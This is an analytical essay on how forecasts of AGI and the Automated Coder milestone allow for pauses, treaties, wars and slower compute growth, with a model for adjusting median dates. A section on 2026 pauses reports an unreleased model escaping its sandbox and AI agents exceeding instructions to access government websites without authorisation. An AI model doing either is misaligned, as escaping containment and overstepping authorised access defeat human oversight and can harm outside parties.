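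The Automated Coder milestone is an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecast for it was late 2030 according to the model and mid-2032 after his adjustments. He moved it later mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. He also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

The project's supplementary material implied that its all-things-considered forecast allowed for bans and wars, as a reader would expect. In a 2026 update, the group acknowledged that its members had not thought much about this and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. It announced that all its forecasts would from then on be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", which it thought would be more informative than trying to allow for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

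The change makes the new forecasts clearer, but the old ones remain ambiguous. Lifland's 10% chance of a date after 2085 might represent difficult technical problems, a lasting treaty or a nuclear war, which would have very different implications. The change also makes old and new forecasts harder to compare. The group reported that its dates had become slightly earlier, but dropping an allowance for slowdowns would make them earlier even if its members had learned nothing new about the technology.

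Taken literally, the new condition excludes wars, bans and even ordinary caution, such as a company spending an extra month testing a model when it could have gone ahead. But it does not assume unlimited resources, because the forecasting model allows for slower growth in chip production, investment and energy.

In the 2026 update, the group's preferred method uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project with Lifland, gave median estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from summer 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

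Brendan Halstead, another member, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He thought the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90% were too confident. Lifland again set his forecast later than the model's. They cited unknown errors, shortages of data and possible bottlenecks in the research. In keeping with the new condition, they did not cite wars or bans.

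### Scenarios are not forecasts

In the same update, the group compared AI 2027 with events so far and estimated that AI had advanced 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Critics have called AI 2027 unrealistically smooth because one advance follows another with little to delay them. The comparison gives that criticism some support, but the group did not attribute the gap to any ban or disaster. Part of the gap comes from lower estimates of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began.

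AI 2027 includes government intervention, some of it meant to speed AI up. In its account of mid-2026, the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The group thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened, and concludes that it has not. Forecasters can therefore overestimate or underestimate what governments will do.

The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo calls the plan a proposal, not a prediction. The scenario assumes an agreement that governments may never make, so the date in its title is not a later forecast from the same group. The project can now also use its model to estimate the effect of a policy that reduces the computing power available for AI development.

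In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord complains that many news outlets reported AI 2027 as a sharp prediction instead of an important illustration. He expects some people to dismiss the whole field when 2027 passes without the events in the scenario. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said at the time that there was only about a 20% chance of things going that fast.

### "Could" and "will"

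Ord also objects to forecasts that assume no interruption. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists 14 mistakes Ord often sees, including forecasting "could" instead of "will". In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the podcast interview behind that list, Ord worries that many forecasters are estimating when people would be able to build advanced AI if they carried on as usual. If a moratorium took effect and 2040 passed without such AI, these forecasters would say they had not been wrong, because "we could have done it". Ord thinks the important question for most people is when the systems will exist.

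Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, defended forecasts of when advanced AI becomes technically feasible, because people need to have worked out by then how to coordinate or how to build it safely. Ord replied that the right forecast to use depends on the decision. He gave the example of a researcher trying to make AI systems act as people intend, who could refine existing methods or look for fundamentally better ones, which would take much longer. If a moratorium might prevent advanced AI until after 2035, the slower project has a better chance of finishing in time. A researcher who considered only when advanced AI could be built would undervalue that project.

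Both positions are reasonable, but for different people. Diplomats negotiating a moratorium should not reassure themselves with a forecast that assumes they will succeed. The researcher in Ord's example has almost no influence on whether the moratorium happens, so should treat it like any other uncertain event.

Ord's own forecast gives some idea of how far apart the two dates might be. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the world will not have AGI by 2040 because people choose not to build it, probably under a verifiable treaty. His median for "transformative AI" is 2038, so he must give it at least a 50% chance by 2040. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

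If the 10% also applies to this milestone, the chance of reaching it by 2040, assuming nobody blocks it, is at least 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56%. The six-point gap could be larger, because both of Ord's figures are minimums. It is still small compared with his general uncertainty, since his 80% confidence range runs from three years to 100.

The AI Futures Project has chosen the kind of forecast that Ord dislikes. But he said that forecasters who make this choice need to be "super clear about it", and the project now is. He had praised it for forecasting several milestones separately and for publishing full probability distributions. By Ord's account in July 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 10% chance within nine months, a 50% chance within about four years and a 90% chance within 14 years.

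Wiblin was less impressed by the long tail of that distribution. He suspected that forecasters who had modelled rapid progress in detail had simply added some probability for later dates. He could not tell whether they had in mind technical obstacles or a war between the United States and China. Ord doubted that they were saying much about war.

### Regulation as a source of delay

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander treats regulation and an international pause separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He adds in a footnote that all of this assumes no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research.

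He then forecasts a "diffusion gap", the time between when AI could do 90% of those jobs and when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. Regulation is his strongest argument for a long gap and accounts for almost all the probability he puts on more than ten years. But he estimates that regulation has delayed Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years. He expects AI to be used first in jobs that need no government approval, and the evidence gathered there to lead to its approval in others.

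This arrangement lets readers see where each kind of deliberate prevention belongs, which the surveys leave unclear. A law forbidding hospitals to use an AI doctor would not change Alexander's date for AGI, but it would lengthen the diffusion gap, where he has allowed for it. A treaty that stopped the research would change the date for AGI, and he says he is leaving that possibility out.

The footnote is easy to miss, though, and the exclusion is large. Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop. If every such pause came before AGI and lasted beyond 2034, and if pauses were equally likely whether progress was fast or slow, his 50% estimate would fall to 30%.

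The correct figure is probably higher than 30%, for two reasons. Alexander expects the point of no return to come after AGI, with a median gap of ten years, so many of the pauses might begin only after AGI exists. He also thinks a pause is more likely if AI takes a long time to arrive, so pauses would mostly occur in scenarios where AGI would not have arrived by 2034 anyway. This is the favourable case from the section on competing risks, in which bans tend to stop technologies that were progressing slowly.

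Alexander faced a similar conversion when he estimated the risk that AI would wipe out humanity. He had put it at 20% before he considered a pause realistic. He decided not to reduce it to 12% to account for a 40% chance of a pause, because pauses are more likely in futures where the risk is already lower, and because he thought a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, without removing it. He concluded that the figures with and without the possibility of a pause were a few points either side of 20%, and rounded both to 20%.

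### Forecasts that state no condition

Many well-known forecasts don't mention interruptions, so readers can only check whether the stated probability is low enough to allow for them. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted AI equivalent to a country full of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030" (quoted by Forethought). If "almost certainly" means 95%, the chance of an interruption that delays this beyond 2030 can be at most 5%, even if the technology is sure to work. Either Amodei thought a long pause or a disastrous war was very unlikely, or he was assuming that neither would happen.

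Questions on forecasting sites are usually unconditional because someone has to settle them. The two main AGI questions on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, ask when a general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. One requires only a "weakly general" system. A ban or war that delayed the announcement would delay the answer, so users have to allow for both when they forecast. A system kept secret would not count, so the answer could also be later than the date when the technology first existed.

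Forethought reports that the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five in the space of five years. Users may have changed their minds about the technology, the chance of an interruption, or both, and readers cannot tell which from a single date. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

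The table below brings these forecasts together. They differ mainly because they use different milestones and judge the technology differently. Different assumptions about interruptions probably explain much less. Removing interruptions raises Ord's chance of transformative AI by 2040 by at least six percentage points and the 2043 essay's total by less than one. Including a pause could lower Alexander's forecast by as much as 20 points, but the answers to the survey's two questions differ by 69 years, mostly for reasons unrelated to bans or wars.

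| Forecast | What it assumes about interruptions | Milestone | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks, 2023 | No major negative disruption to science | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, jobs, 2023 | Nothing stated | Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, 2023 | Five kinds of interruption included | Nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 |
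| The same, with those five factors removed | None of the five occurs | The same | 1.06% by 2043 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, late 2025 | Main Metaculus questions include them | AGI, under several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Unclear | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Unclear | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by 2030 |
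| Halstead, 2026 | As fast as technically feasible | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | No nuclear war or similar catastrophe, no international pause | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Ord, 2026 | Chance of a moratorium included | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 |

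## Estimating the chance and length of an interruption to AI

To turn a forecast that assumes no interruption into an unconditional one, a reader needs three numbers for each kind of interruption: the chance that it begins by a given date, how much of the world's AI work it stops, and how long it delays the milestone. Most published estimates give only the first, which can mislead. A pause at a single company is quite likely but may stop only part of its work for a few weeks, while a treaty between the United States and China is much less likely in the next few years but could stop most of the leading research for a decade.

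The length of the delay is hard to estimate because the date of a milestone depends on who gets there first. Suppose the leading company would build AGI in January 2030 and its closest rival would do so in July 2030. If only the leader stops for two years, AGI arrives six months late, even if the leader was doing half of the world's research. So a forecaster needs to know who would keep working as well as how much work would stop.

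### Forecasts of pauses, treaties and limits on computing power

In 2023 Metaculus held a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. These were some of their median forecasts:

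| Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing capacity | 2027 | 15% |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| Compulsory software on chips to track their use | 2028 | 7% |
| Restrictions on language models calling themselves | 2027 | 7% |
| US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs | 2030 | 16% |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment | Before 2027 | 50% |

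With so few people answering each question, one more pessimist could have moved a median by several points.

The workshop also produced a rare estimate of a restriction's effect. Participants estimated that if no law stopped language models from calling themselves, there was a 90% chance the models would improve themselves by rewriting the software that lets them act as agents. With such a law, they put the chance at 67%. Since they thought the law was 7% likely, allowing for it lowers the forecast by 0.07 × 23, or 1.6 percentage points. The law would have to be far more likely or more effective to change the unconditional forecast much.

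The participants expected a disaster to make governments more willing to act. They gave limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and 10% if it did not. Moderate catastrophes included any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister of China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States to express concern publicly. They thought such a disaster was 80% likely by 2030. An AI accident could therefore cause a long delay through the government's response even if it did almost no direct damage to research, and a forecaster who estimates accidents and bans separately will miss this effect.

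Forecasts of an AI treaty depend heavily on what the question requires. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20% chance that by 2030 both countries would be party to a treaty that controlled or monitored AI development. A year later, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, the chance was 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. A separate question on the same page asked whether the two countries would sign such a treaty, and forecasters gave a 26% chance by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 50% by 2040. Governments often sign treaties they never bring into force, which may explain part of the gap, but fewer than 30 people answered each question.

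In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to limit AGI before 2030. This is compatible with Scott Alexander's 40% chance of a well-designed pause, because his figure covers the whole period until AI becomes impossible to stop. By his median dates, that period could last into the 2040s.

Forecasters were also sceptical about voluntary pauses until companies began to announce them. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether at least one of those companies would announce before 2026 that it was halting all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In mid-2025 the forecast was 2.5%. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12%, although both would settle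 in the same way. Under the rules, a pause of any length would have counted, even one day.

OpenAI announced its first pause less than eight months after that deadline. By 10 October 2026, traders on another market, Polymarket, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). None of these three prices helps much with forecasting AGI, because a company can meet a market's definition of a pause without causing any noticeable delay.

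### Pauses and government requests in 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios described it as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the company's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that this pause came after AI agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also postponed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

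The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its research on those days, and no rival had been close behind, the direct delay to AI would have been less than a month. The new rules may matter more because they continue after the pause ends. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and reviews each one before staff can use it.

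Extrapolating from two pauses would be unwise. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the September pause was the company's second in three months. At that rate OpenAI would pause eight times a year, and if each pause lasted two weeks, it would lose almost a third of its working time. But the company may have fixed the problems that caused the first two pauses, or more capable models may cause worse problems.

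A pause by several companies would have more effect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult, and also reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing its training, so it may no longer be willing to pause once it has more chips.

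Surveys of AI researchers' views on the pace of progress are a poor guide to whether companies will agree to a pause, because most researchers do not decide when a company trains its next model.

The American government has intervened more directly in research on cryptography. According to reports in late 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked AI companies to pause this work. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had stopped. A day later, The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that they had. It said that Anthropic had held back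 since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI neither announced nor denied a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

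This interruption is small so far. Three companies stopped research on one subject, weaknesses in encryption, about two months ago. That gives forecasters no reason to change their dates for AGI. The episode is better evidence about the chance of future interruptions, since it suggests that a government can get three fierce competitors to stop a line of research within weeks and without passing a law.

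Encryption may be a special case, however. Altman said so, and called it "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". Companies that depend on encryption also have reasons to avoid breaking it. They would have much more to lose from a halt to their main business. In the 1990s the American government tried to control the use and export of encryption software and eventually failed.

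The NSA is considering stricter rules, including security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei says the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If so, public records understate how often governments intervene, and forecasting questions that count only announced interventions will miss some cases.

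To halt a whole field, states would also need to know that other states had stopped. Speakers discussing a treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compare this to the American and Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons, which let each side check that the other had dismantled what it promised to. For AI, the equivalent might be checking that a country had shut down a data centre. Such arrangements take time to negotiate and build, so governments would probably keep them for years, whereas OpenAI could begin a pause in a day and end it within a fortnight.

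### War over Taiwan

Taiwan's largest chip maker, TSMC, produces most of the advanced chips used for AI, so a war there could interrupt AI without anyone intending to. When the essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. These figures imply that if China did not invade by the end of 2027, there would be a 19% chance of an invasion in the following two years (15 ÷ 78). The essayist, who was not an expert on China, thought the 22% might be a bit high and had bet accordingly. But the estimates probably left out blockades, which could also stop chip exports.

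These figures are high compared with Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's estimate of a 30% chance that war would derail AGI by 2043. The estimates may still be consistent, because an invasion might leave the factories working or come after AGI. But anyone who accepts Manifold's price has to take war seriously even in a forecast for 2030. The essayist complained that AI forecasters rarely say whether they have considered war, and usually assume that any conflict with China would be about AI.

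Estimates of the resulting delay vary far more than estimates of the chance of war. The essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The length of the delay would depend partly on whether TSMC's engineers could leave, since much of what they know is not written down, and partly on whether the war spread to factories elsewhere, such as TSMC's plant in Arizona and Intel's plants in the United States.

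A war could also speed AI up. If American or Chinese leaders came to see AI as a decisive weapon, they might start secret programmes, give them almost unlimited money and take less care over safety. The essay treats this as possible, but also describes hypothetical attacks on data centres and chip factories that would delay AGI significantly.

If chip production stops, a government cannot buy new chips, though it could take existing ones from other uses. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year, so doubling AI researchers' share of existing chips would replace only about six months of growth. If the loss of Taiwan stopped growth for 20 months, the doubling would shorten the delay to about 14 months. Military spending is more likely to speed AI up on balance if the factories survive, or if the leading country is already so close to AGI that it needs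 no more chips.

An interruption may do the most harm to a country that would not have built AGI first. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a war over Taiwan that merges with the wars in Ukraine and Iran, while economic warfare destroys investment in American AI and China takes the lead by 2030. The essay gives no probability for this scenario. Such a war would badly disrupt American research but might hardly change the date when AGI is first built. One reader replied that a collapse of trade between the United States and China would hurt AI in both countries.

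### Nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so forecasters have no useful record of comparable events for nuclear war. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate in such cases. After n years without an event, it puts the chance that the next m years will also pass without one at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 81 years since 1945 and four left until the end of 2030, this is 82/86, which leaves a chance of about 5% that someone uses a nuclear weapon in that time. The rule ignores everything known about current politics. The estimate also includes a single battlefield strike, which might not delay AI at all, so the chance of a nuclear war that stops AI research should be lower.

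Pandemic estimates come mostly from expert judgement. Clancy used 2022 tournament forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that chance is about 0.2% for any four-year period among superforecasters and 0.5% among biosecurity experts. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer put the chance that a pandemic would derail AGI by 2043 at 10%, or around 2% for four years, which is several times higher. The figures measure different things, since a pandemic could close laboratories and factories without killing 1% of humanity.

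The tournament's track record does not show which group to believe. Its organisers found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Accuracy over three years is also limited evidence about rare disasters over eighty.

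A financial collapse could slow AI progress even if it were milder than the depression that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer allowed for. Investors could lose confidence in AI companies while the rest of the economy continued to grow. The companies would still have their chips and most of their staff, so research would continue, but they would buy fewer new chips. The length of the delay would depend on how closely progress in AI follows growth in computing power.

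### What happens when computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. They measured progress by the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the time a person would need for the software tasks that the agents can complete with 50% reliability. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the computing power that companies used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

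In the model, the time horizon depends on the amount of computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training computing power, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is an unknown function that turns the product into a time horizon. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of A soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing power. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, everything then depends on how fast the total grows:

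growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

The constant c comes from data for 2019 to 2025, when both quantities grew steadily and their ratio was therefore constant. The model assumes that this ratio will not change, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. When Whitfill and colleagues also included the work of human researchers, and assumed that companies kept hiring at the old rate, the time horizon's growth slowed by about 45% instead of 50%.

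They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power, in which growth slows after about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029, but with slower growth in computing power it would do so in 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. For example, six doublings take 42 months at the old rate and 84 months at half that rate, a delay of three and a half years. For twelve doublings, the delay would be seven years.

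To test the model, the researchers compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used nearly the same algorithms for every size. Time horizons grew with computing power in roughly the proportion the model requires, but the gains seemed to level off for the largest language models. Allowing for this lengthened the model's delays, from two years to seven for one-week tasks. The researchers did not consider data from only two families decisive.

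A more serious objection is that the model rules out a "software-only singularity", as the researchers acknowledge. In this scenario, AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that a shortage of chips no longer holds them back. If AI can replace human researchers and make much better use of each experiment, the model will overestimate the delay, most of all for the most advanced milestones, the ones AGI forecasters care about. Someone who gives such a singularity a 50% chance should make two forecasts, one with a long delay and one with little or none, and average their probabilities for each date, rather than halve the delay.

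In the model, if growth in computing power falls by some fraction for a certain time and then returns to its old rate, every later milestone is delayed by that fraction multiplied by the time. A financial collapse that halved growth for three years would delay milestones by a year and a half. A war that stopped growth for 20 months would delay them by 20 months, unless factories later made up some of the lost production.

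### Why a one-year halt need not cause a one-year delay

The same reasoning applies to deliberate pauses. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year but let companies keep buying chips and running small experiments. When the ban ends, the companies have as many chips as they would have had anyway, and algorithms about as good. They need some months to train new models, but a milestone that was several years away may arrive almost on time.

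Now suppose that companies can keep improving their algorithms for a year, but the computing power they may use is frozen and they have no extra chips when the year ends. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as increasing computing power about 3.5-fold, although their data are consistent with anything from 2-fold to 37-fold. Computing power used for training grows about 4.5-fold a year, so algorithms account for 45% of progress, measured in doublings. The freeze would therefore delay progress by the other 55% of a year, or between six and seven months. This is close to the five-month delay from a twelve-month pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, but the reason is different because companies in that example keep installing chips.

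Six months is probably too low for a strict freeze. In the model, algorithms improve only because researchers have more and more computing power for experiments. If the freeze covered experiments too, algorithmic progress would fade over several months and the delay would approach a full year. A treaty's terms, particularly whether they limit experiments and chip production, could matter as much as how long it lasts.

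A milestone due during the halt can't be reached until the halt ends. If AGI was three months away when a twelve-month halt began, it will be at least nine months late, no matter how many chips have piled up.

AI work can also move to other countries, so a halt in the United States would delay AGI only until the nearest foreign competitor built it, and some American researchers might move abroad to help. But the competitor might slow down if it had been copying American methods or buying American chips.

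The delay could be longer than the halt. Researchers might take other jobs, and governments might bring in permanent rules when the halt ended. Companies are unlikely to keep buying chips for years if they cannot use them, so the argument that chips will accumulate is much stronger for a six-month pause than for a ten-year one. European companies did not return to genetically modified crops when the EU's halt ended, and AI companies might have to rebuild after a long ban.

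Metaculus has one of the few direct forecasts of such a delay. Fifteen forecasters gave a median date for AGI of May 2030 if three AI companies agreed before 2026 to constrain their models' capabilities, and April 2028 if they did not. The companies made no such agreement. The 25-month difference may not be the delay an agreement would have caused, because companies might be more willing to agree if their models were advancing alarmingly fast, or if progress was so slow that they had little to lose. But it suggests these forecasters expected any agreement to be more than symbolic.

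### From a possible pause to a later date

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nothing interrupts progress. That is close to Metaculus's July 2026 median forecast of November 2030 for the first general AI system. The Metaculus date should already allow for interruptions, so a reader should not apply the following correction to it.

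To keep the calculation simple, assume a constant arrival hazard, which has to be 17.3% a year to give a median of four years. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2028, there is a chance p of a pause, which delays all later progress by d years. For any date after that delay is over, the chance that AGI has still not arrived is:

P(not yet arrived) = (1 − p) × e^(−0.173t) + p × e^(−0.173(t − d))

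The variable t is the number of years since the end of 2026. The first term covers futures without a pause, and the second covers futures with a pause, which have had d fewer years of useful work.

The low case uses the 5% chance of a treaty to limit AGI and assumes a one-year pause, which causes a five-month delay because chips accumulate during the pause. The high case uses Alexander's 40%, as if it applied to 2028, and assumes a three-year pause followed by a year of rebuilding.

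| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 5% | 40% |
| Length of the pause | 1 year | 3 years |
| Delay if it happens | 5 months | 4 years |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 50% | 36% |
| New median date | January 2031 | December 2032 |

In the low case, the median moves by only eight days. In the high case, it moves by almost two years, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls by 14 percentage points. That chance would fall further if governments were more likely to pause when progress was fast.

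An interruption moves the median date substantially only if both its chance and its length are large. A 40% chance of a five-month delay moves the median by about two months, and a 5% chance of a four-year delay moves it by two and a half months. A forecaster who has studied only the politics, or only the chips, could therefore be wrong about the median date by more than a year.

The same formula applies to a catastrophe. If there is a 37% chance of a war over Taiwan at the start of 2028, and the war causes a 20-month delay, the median moves back by about eight months, to September 2031. If chip production instead takes 15 years to recover, the median moves to late 2033, but more than a quarter of the probability falls after 2042.

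## Reporting and scoring forecasts that may be interrupted

A forecaster who has both a conditional and an unconditional forecast has to decide which to publish. The two forecasts are useful to different people, and either can mislead when published alone.

Suppose two forecasters both give a technology a 36% chance of arriving by 2040. One thinks engineers would have a 60% chance if nobody could stop them, but that a ban is quite likely. The other thinks the engineers would have only a 40% chance, and sees an independent 10% risk of a ban. Their unconditional forecasts match even though they disagree about both the engineering and the politics. If every government promised to leave the technology alone, one forecast would rise to 60% and the other to 40%. Forecasts conditional on nobody stopping the technology show the technical disagreement, so the forecasters can look for evidence that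 would settle it, such as a working prototype.

The managers of a hospital or a pension fund need the unconditional forecast, since it makes little difference to their plans whether a technology is missing because it was banned or because it never worked. If they relied on the 60%, they would too often prepare for a technology that doesn't arrive.

### Forecasting one's own decision

An unconditional forecast can mislead people who have the power to impose a ban, because it already includes a guess about what they will do. Suppose a minister's advisers become 95% sure that she will ban a dangerous technology. Even if engineers would have a 60% chance of success without a ban, the unconditional chance of arrival falls to 3%. If she takes the 3% as a measure of the danger, she may decide that a ban is unnecessary, and the chance goes back up to 60%. She should instead compare what would happen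 with and without a ban.

Some philosophers go further and doubt that people can sensibly assign probabilities to their own choices at all. Liu and Price ask whether someone can believe it is 70% probable that she will do something while she is still choosing whether to do it. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that unconditional probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberation. Hájek rejects the main arguments that people cannot sensibly assign such probabilities, and suggests many uses for them, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. A government does not have to settle this dispute, because even if the minister can estimate the probability that she will impose a ban, that probability is not a reason for or against imposing it.

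An outside investor doesn't have this difficulty because she can't choose whether the government bans the technology. She should estimate the chance of a ban as she would the chance of a drought.

Many decision-makers have only partial control over whether a technology is prevented. A member of parliament controls one vote and has to guess how the other members will vote. A government that imposes a ten-year ban usually cannot bind its successors, so it should estimate the chance that one of them will lift it.

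### The American budget baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, deliberately publishes conditional forecasts. Its "baseline" shows what would happen to the federal budget over ten years if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. On that assumption, CBO (2026) projects that the annual deficit will grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, and that federal debt will rise from 101% to 120% of GDP. The projections reflect trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and laws in place on 14 January 2026.

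This spares CBO from having to guess how politicians will vote, which would be hard to do accurately and even harder to do neutrally. It also gives Congress a common starting point, because CBO measures the effects of policy options against the baseline, according to CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the baseline already allowed for a 50% chance of a tax cut, the tax cut would appear to cost half as much as it really would.

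Readers can still mistake the baseline for a prediction. ThinkAdvisor (2026) explained that $3 trillion of the projected deficit reduction depended on tariffs staying in place for a decade, although the Supreme Court was about to rule on many of them. Without that $3 trillion, deficits over the decade would be about an eighth larger. Yet the same story discussed what it would mean if CBO's "forecasts pan out".

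The condition "no change in the law" also has exceptions. In its budget for 2027, the U.S. government explains that the baseline follows current law "generally—but not always". For example, it treats certain expiring taxes as continuing. CRFB's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) describes a much larger exception. When the trust funds that pay for Social Security run out, the law requires an average cut of 28% in retirement and survivor benefits, but the baseline assumes that the government will keep paying them in full.

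Auerbach and Gale (2026) supplement the baseline with projections that assume policies they consider more realistic, such as making temporary tax cuts permanent. Debt reaches 175% of GDP by 2056 in the baseline, and their alternative results are worse. CBO also publishes estimates of how its projections would change under different future laws. Comparing these alternatives shows how much the projections depend on the assumed policy, but a planner still has to judge how likely each policy is.

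### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The terms of reference excluded new climate policies, so none of the scenarios included this form of deliberate prevention. The researchers, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, said it was not possible to give any scenario a likelihood.

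The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001. He and others argued that experts should provide probabilities, because decision-makers would otherwise inevitably supply their own without using established techniques for controlling bias (summarised in IPCC 2007). Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the possible outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. Schneider had a point about what users would do. That same summer, climate modellers who needed a probability range for future warming assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely, which is itself a judgement about probability.

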